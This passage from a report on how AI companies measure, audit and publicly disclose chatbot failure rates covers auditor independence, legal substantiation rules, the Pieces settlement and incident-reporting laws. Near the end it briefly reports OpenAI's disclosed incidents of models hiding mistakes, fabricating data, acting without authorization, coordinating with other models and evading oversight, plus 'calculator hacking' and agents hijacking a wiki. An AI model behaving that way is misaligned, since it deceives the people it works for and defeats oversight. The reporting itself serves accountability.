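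A month before those terms appeared, SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR lacked the independence, staff and authority for the job. METR had disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. SE Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Anthropic could also withdraw the access at any time.

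Giving up the veto answers part of this criticism, but the social ties remain, and six people can't examine everything a large company does. METR's record is some evidence of its independence. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but judged that the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An evaluator anxious to please the company probably wouldn't have published that second judgment.

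The five-step audit also depends less on the auditor's character than a general risk assessment does, because a public draw fixes the sample and a second team can regrade the same conversations. Independence matters most in judging borderline cases and deciding what to exclude, so a company could ask two unconnected auditors to grade the sample and publish both counts.

An auditor chosen and paid by the company has a reason to be lenient if it wants repeat business. The company might also hire several auditors and publish only the best result. If the true rate is exactly at the limit the company claims, one audit at 95% confidence has up to a 5% chance of wrongly supporting the claim, and five independent audits have up to a 23% chance that at least one does. Publicly registering each audit before it starts would let readers see how many the company had commissioned.

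Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that supervises US accounting firms. They call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they assess. For example, developers could pay into a common fund, and the oversight body could assign the auditors.

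Cost is a weaker objection for a large developer than for a small one. If reading a conversation takes five minutes and a grader costs $60 an hour, 100,000 conversations would cost about $500,000. Sampling suspicious conversations more heavily would reduce the reading, but a claim of rarity still requires reading many unsuspicious ones, as in the two-stage example earlier. A small developer could make a weaker claim and pay for a smaller sample.

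### Protecting users and trade secrets

The trade-secret objection is partly valid for general risk assessments. METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Readers learned that METR had relied on this evidence but couldn't evaluate it themselves.

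A failure rate needs much less secrecy, because a competitor can learn almost nothing about how to train a model from the number of harmful answers in a random sample. The total number of conversations may be commercially sensitive, but the auditor can publish the sample size, the count of harmful answers and the interval without it. Secrecy also needn't stop auditors from working with rival companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. An auditor with similar access could apply one definition of failure to several companies' chatbots, which no company can do alone.

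Users' privacy is the more serious obstacle, because graders have to read what people wrote. Graders could work in the company's offices on computers that can't copy or send data. They would see conversations with names removed and take away only their tallies. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest letting only part of the audit team see sensitive company information, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest having AI summarise material that is too sensitive to share. This would be risky for counting rare failures, since one inaccurate summary could omit a real case or add a false one.

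Privacy-preserving computation can reduce how much of the logs anyone reads. A secure enclave, a protected part of a processor, can produce a signed statement of which program it ran. The auditor could supply a grading model, and the enclave could check each sampled conversation against the published hash and grade it. The company could not alter the result. A zero-knowledge proof lets the company prove mathematically that a given program produced a given count from the hashed records, without showing the records to anyone. But creating the proof takes far more computing than running the program, which is a serious drawback when the program is a large language model.

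Both methods show that the right grader ran on the right records, but they don't correct the grader's mistakes, so the on-site team still has to read the conversations the grader flags. With 99.9% specificity, a sample of 100,000 conversations would produce about 100 false alarms, which one person could review in about a day at five minutes each. The auditor could write the planted failures without using anyone's private messages.

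## What should a public claim disclose, and what does the law require?

An audited rate is useful to the public only if the company discloses enough detail for readers to interpret it. A minimum disclosure has ten items.

| Item | What the company should state |
|---|---|
| Definition | What counted as a failure, with a borderline example |
| Unit of exposure | Whether the rate is per message, conversation, query or user |
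| Population | Which products and users the figure covers, and what share of use it leaves out |
| Period | The dates and the model version |
| Sample | How many cases the company examined and how it chose them |
| Failures found | The raw count, even if it is zero |
| Grader accuracy | What share of known failures the grader caught, and who checked its flags |
| Interval | The range of rates compatible with the count |
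| Absolute number | The estimated number of failures in the period |
| Outside check | Who verified the figure, and which parts of it |

Companies are most likely to leave out the raw count and the sample size, and readers can't work them out from a percentage. A rate of 0.001% could mean one failure in 100,000 conversations or 100 failures in 10 million. The true rate could be more than five times the reported rate in the first case, but only about 20% higher in the second.

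Google's claim of "less than one in every 7 million unique queries" partly covers at most three of the ten items: the definition, the unit and the population. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations covers most of the ten.

### Rewriting "this is extremely rare"

Suppose a chatbot urges a user to commit suicide, the conversation spreads online, and a spokesperson says "this is extremely rare". With invented numbers, a complete version might read:

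> In March, about 1 in 135,000 conversations in our consumer app, or roughly 2,200 out of 300 million, contained a reply that urged the user to harm or kill themselves. Replies that discussed suicide without encouraging it did not count. The figure covers version 4.2 of our model and excludes business customers, outside developers and temporary chats, which together make up 18% of all use. An outside auditor drew 600,000 conversations at random. A second model graded them all, and trained reviewers read the 640 it flagged and confirmed four failures. In a separate test, the grading model flagged 270 of 300 known failures, so we raised the estimate to allow for those it missed. The true rate could be anywhere from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 53,000, or about 600 to 5,700 conversations. The auditor also regraded the flagged conversations but did not check that our logs were complete.

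Four failures in 600,000 is 1 in 150,000, and dividing by the grader's 90% sensitivity gives 1 in 135,000. The interval treats the 90% as exact, but the test is also compatible with a sensitivity of about 86%, which would raise the upper limit by another 5%. The company should not add the viral conversation to the four unless the random draw picked it.

The rate, unit, month and absolute number come first because reporters may quote only a sentence or two, and coverage of Google's figure soon omitted its qualifications. A company would most like to omit the absolute number, because "2,200 in March" sounds less reassuring than "extremely rare", even though both describe the same chatbot.

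On the day a failure goes viral, the company may have no such data. It could then say: "The conversation is genuine. We don't yet know how often this happens, and we will publish an estimate by April 30." In the United States, the company also has a legal reason to prefer this statement to an unsupported claim that the failure is "extremely rare".

### Evidence has to come before the claim

The US Federal Trade Commission requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it. The FTC (1984) explained in a policy statement that such a claim implies the advertiser has evidence, and that consumers would rely on it less if they knew the advertiser had none. A company can therefore break the law by making a claim without evidence, even if the claim is true. The rule still applies, and Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026) gives the same advice to companies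 that sell food, cosmetics and medical devices.

An advertiser that mentions a particular kind of evidence must have at least that much. "Our tests show that this is extremely rare" requires tests that show it. Otherwise, the amount of evidence required depends on six factors: the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. For a claim about a chatbot encouraging suicide, the possible consequences are severe and a large developer can afford a proper sample, so a few dozen reruns of the viral prompt would probably not be enough. Advertisers also need evidence for claims they only imply. The law firm Kelley Drye's guide, *Advertising and Marketing Standards*, adds that health and safety claims generally need stronger support.

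If a company calls a failure extremely rare on Monday but doesn't complete its first audit until Friday, it lacked a reasonable basis for the claim on Monday, even if the audit finds a rate below 1 in 10 million. The FTC says it may consider later evidence when deciding whether to bring a case, whether the company's earlier evidence was adequate, and how strict an order should be. If the later evidence proves the claim true, the agency would often consider a complaint inappropriate. But it won't wait for a company to create evidence after making a claim.

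The company might argue that "extremely rare" needs no evidence because it is puffery, meaning a boast or other statement too vague to measure. According to a legal outline from ANA (2024), the US advertisers' association, the same words can be puffery in one context and an objective claim in another. When a parent asks whether a chatbot might tell a child to die, "extremely rare" sounds like a factual answer from someone who has checked. The puffery argument would be stronger for a slogan such as "the chatbot you can trust".

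A reply to a reporter may also not count as advertising. The closest precedent concerns Nike, which publicly defended conditions in its suppliers' factories. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that such replies to criticism could be commercial speech, and so subject to the state's laws on false advertising. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without deciding the question, and the parties then settled. A company takes a clearer legal risk if it repeats the claim on a product page or in a sales presentation.

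In 2025 the FTC applied the rule to an AI accuracy figure in a case against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, and the underlying model's developers had trained it to classify only academic writing. The complaint was therefore partly about the kind of text the figure covered, since accuracy on one kind may not hold for another.

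### The Pieces Technologies settlement

A 2024 settlement between Texas and Pieces Technologies is the closest case to one about a claim that harmful outputs are rare. Pieces is a Dallas company whose software summarizes hospital patients' condition and treatment. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that a model presents as fact. Both limits equal 1 in 100,000, so a customer would need the definitions of "critical" and "severe" to know how the claims differed.

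In a press release announcing the settlement, the Texas Attorney General (2024) said the state's investigation had found that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the software. The press release does not give the error rate that investigators thought was correct or explain how they tested the claim.

By the rule of three, Pieces could have supported its advertised rate of severe errors by correctly grading about 300,000 summaries and finding none. It had generated more than 5.4 million, enough for such a sample. But a grader has to compare each summary with the patient's record, and at five minutes each, 300,000 would take 25,000 hours. Even if the advertised rate was correct, the 5.4 million summaries could have contained up to 54 severe errors.

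Earlier, after its first million summaries, Pieces Technologies had announced that it was "on track" for fewer than one severe error per million. A million summaries could not have confirmed that forecast. Even if graders had read every one and found no severe errors, the upper bound on the severe error rate would have been 1 in 333,000.

Under the settlement, Pieces must disclose what its metrics mean and how it calculates them, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*. Pieces can instead have an independent auditor substantiate its figures, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The company must also tell customers about known risks and limitations of its products, and it may not make unsubstantiated claims about their accuracy. Pieces has 30 days to answer the state's written questions about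 compliance (Privacy World, 2024).

The agreement lasts five years and includes no financial penalty, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* notes that a breach of the agreement counts as prima facie evidence of a violation of state consumer law, so a court would presume a violation unless Pieces could rebut it.

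Pieces admitted nothing and told The HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its hallucination rate accurately. Pieces also objected that the press release discussed the safety of its products when the agreement covered only how it reported hallucination rates. No court tested the figure, so the settlement doesn't establish that it was false.

Pieces also pointed out that the industry has no standard way to classify hallucinations in hospital summaries by severity. That is a fair defence against the charge that it used the wrong definition, but without a standard, customers can't interpret "severe" unless the company defines it. The settlement now requires Pieces to do so.

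### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Recent state lawsuits against OpenAI concern broader claims about safety. Oregon sued on November 17, 2026, accusing the company of misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe for children. OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on the state's Unlawful Trade Practices Act and seeks at least $2.035 billion. Oregon alleges that OpenAI knew its protections for minors were inadequate, and that ChatGPT for Teens failed to alert parents when children asked about subjects such as suicide and eating disorders.

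Eight other states had filed separate suits in October. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about safety and not adequately disclosing known risks. Florida's complaint, filed in June, comes closest to a dispute about how often errors occur. The state's Attorney General alleges that ChatGPT is prone to dangerous errors that OpenAI "has actively downplayed".

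These are allegations, and OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. In its reply to the eight states, quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI said "no system can be perfect". That would be true whether a chatbot failed once in a billion conversations or once in a hundred, so it doesn't help readers judge how often ChatGPT fails.

The states have a similar gap in their evidence. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, told OPB that the suit arose from incidents across the country, not from a specific incident in Oregon. *AG Rayfield Launches "Keeping Kids Safe" Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026), which announces the suit, also cites studies in which ChatGPT exposed children to harmful messages. Neither incidents nor tests with chosen prompts show how often children receive harmful answers. The lawsuits could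 fill this gap, since each side in a US civil case can demand relevant records from the other. The states could ask for any failure rates OpenAI has measured for teenagers.

A low rate wouldn't necessarily defeat these claims. If a company tells parents that a product is safe for children, a court may care more about what the company knew and left out than about whether the failure affected one child in 1,000 or one in 100,000.

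### Incident reports without denominators

AI-specific laws mostly require companies to report individual incidents. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It doesn't have to cover how many times people used the model or how the company noticed the problem.

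Most viral failures would not qualify as critical incidents. The law mainly covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A reply that encouraged one person to commit suicide would normally fall outside it. Reports of critical incidents are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office must publish anonymized summaries each year, which will give the public some totals but no rates.

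SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. This exception makes SB 53 more forgiving than the FTC's rule, although a numerical claim made without data would be hard to call reasonable.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, a shorter deadline than California's. It still produces a list of incidents rather than a rate. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) notes that no federal law specifically requires companies to test chatbots for harm to children. The advocacy group wants Congress to require companies to run such tests and publish the results. Those results would be more informative if the law also required companies to report how often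 harmful outputs occur in real use.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, such as those that lead to a death or serious harm to someone's health. It does not require them to report an incident rate. But the European Commission can demand any information it needs to assess a provider's compliance, and can evaluate the model. The Commission could therefore ask for the number of conversations behind an incident count, the sampling method and the grader's accuracy. The public might never see the answers, because the Act protects confidential business information.

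Such reports may tell the public little. After OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki in 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that no US law required the company to disclose the incident. The Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when.

California's SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, comes closer to requiring useful numbers. As enacted in October 2025, it requires operators to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they have for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The state will publish the data. But the number of referrals measures how often a safeguard worked, and it can rise because more people used the chatbot, more of them were in distress, or the operator became better at noticing. If an operator reports 50,000 referrals, that figure doesn't show whether another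 500 or 500,000 conversations needed one and didn't get it. To estimate that, the operator would have to grade a random sample of the conversations that led to no referral.

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. If auditors check only whether a developer follows its own safety framework, they will verify a failure rate only if the framework includes one. A developer could make such audits more useful by committing in its framework to publish certain failure rates.

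OpenAI's voluntary disclosures have the same limitation as the mandatory ones. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a process for disclosing misbehavior by its models, along with six reports from the previous six months. *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) describes cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data. *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* (CBS News) reports that the framework also covers models that act without authorization, coordinate with other models or evade oversight.

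OpenAI's six reports in six months don't show that failures happened once a month, because OpenAI chose which cases to report and one report can describe a behavior that occurred thousands of times. For example, a single report could cover calculator hacking, which GPT-5.4 did in about one answer in 2,800. A company that published 60 reports might have a worse model, or it might search harder and disclose more. Regulators could reduce this ambiguity by adding three questions to their forms: how many times the behavior occurred, how many opportunities there were for it to occur, and how the company looked for it.

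### How drug labels define "rare"

European drug labels use fixed frequency categories. The European Commission's 2009 guideline on product information defines them by the share of patients affected.

| Term | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Very common | At least 1 in 10 |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Very rare | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
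| Not known | No estimate is possible from the available data |

By these definitions, OpenAI's measured rates for GPT-5.4 would make fabricated facts uncommon, harassment rare and unsafe help with self-harm very rare. But OpenAI counted answers, while the drug categories count patients. In the first section's example, the chatbot's failure was very rare per message but only rare per weekly user. An AI standard would therefore need to specify the unit as well as the thresholds for each category.

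The guideline also covers side effects that doctors or patients report after a drug goes on sale but that nobody saw in trials. These are comparable to AI failures that go viral. The company has to add up the patients in every study that could have detected the side effect. If none of 3,600 patients had it, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,200, and the company has to label the side effect "rare". It can't say "very rare" just because it saw no cases, since 3,600 patients are too few to support that.

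A chatbot company could follow the same procedure after a viral failure. If earlier random audits covered 2,000 users and found no similar case, it could call the failure "uncommon". With 20,000 users it could say "rare", and with 100,000 "very rare". A company with no audit would have to say the frequency is "not known". Under this rule, a company benefits from examining more cases.

### What Waymo publishes

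Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes how many miles its cars have driven without a human driver, how many crashes they have had at several levels of severity, and how its crash rates compare with estimates for human drivers in the same cities.

Outsiders can check part of Waymo's crash count, the numerator of its crash rate. Since 2021 the US road-safety agency has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, and it publishes the reports. A crash that Waymo left out of its own count could still appear there. The agency warns that its data are not adjusted for miles driven, so, like AI incident reports, they don't give a rate on their own. Waymo voluntarily supplies the mileage needed to calculate one.

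Crash rates for driverless cars and human drivers are hard to compare because human drivers fail to report many minor crashes to the police, while a driverless car records nearly everything. Researchers have to estimate the unreported crashes or compare only serious ones, which are more likely to be reported.

Chatbots are harder to check this way. A crash usually causes damage at a specific place and often involves a second party with a reason to report it, but a harmful reply may have only one witness. A public register of serious chatbot incidents would therefore miss more cases than the crash reports do, but it could still expose a false claim. If a company reported three severe failures in a year and the register listed 12 confirmed ones, the company would have to explain the difference.

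### Companies' objections to disclosure

Companies have some good reasons to worry that people will misread their numbers. OpenAI's 0.15% figure for suicidal planning or intent, for example, is easy to mistake for the share of users that ChatGPT harmed. At the same failure rate, a company with more users will have more failures, so a count of failures on its own can make a popular product look dangerous.

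People also misread words such as "rare". In a 2004 study, Knapp, Raynor and Berry told some patients that a statin's side effect was "rare" and gave others the numerical frequency. Those who saw the word estimated the risk at about 18% on average, compared with about 2% for those who saw the number. Both averages were too high. A company that calls a failure "rare" may therefore alarm the public more than one that says "1 in 135,000". Companies can reduce the remaining confusion by publishing both the rate and the absolute number of failures.

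Whether disclosure helps attackers depends on what the company discloses. Attackers can't use the overall rate to choose a prompt, but they might be able to use a detailed breakdown, such as one showing that the grader catches 95% of dangerous requests in English but only 40% in another language. The company could publish the overall sensitivity and give the breakdown to an auditor. SB 53 has a reasonable rule for safety documents. Developers may redact details to protect public safety or cybersecurity, but they generally have to describe what they removed and why.

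The most serious objection to disclosure is that it penalizes companies for measuring. Pieces advertised a specific number and was investigated, whereas a competitor that promised "industry-leading accuracy" might have been able to defend the claim as puffery. Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's published figures to estimate harmful conversations across all companies' chatbots, partly because the other companies had published less. Internal measurements can also help plaintiffs prove that a company knew about a problem. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against measuring a failure rate unless the company expects a good result.

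The FTC's rule removes part of this incentive, because a company without data can't lawfully advertise that a failure is rare. But the company can still say nothing or offer vague reassurance. Regulators could require every large chatbot developer to report the same few rates under the same definitions, so that no company looks worse merely because it measured. They could also protect a company from penalties for an honest estimate that later proves wrong, provided that it published its method and corrected the figure promptly. That protection should cover only the estimate, so that a company that accurately measured a serious failure and then did nothing about it is still liable for the harm.
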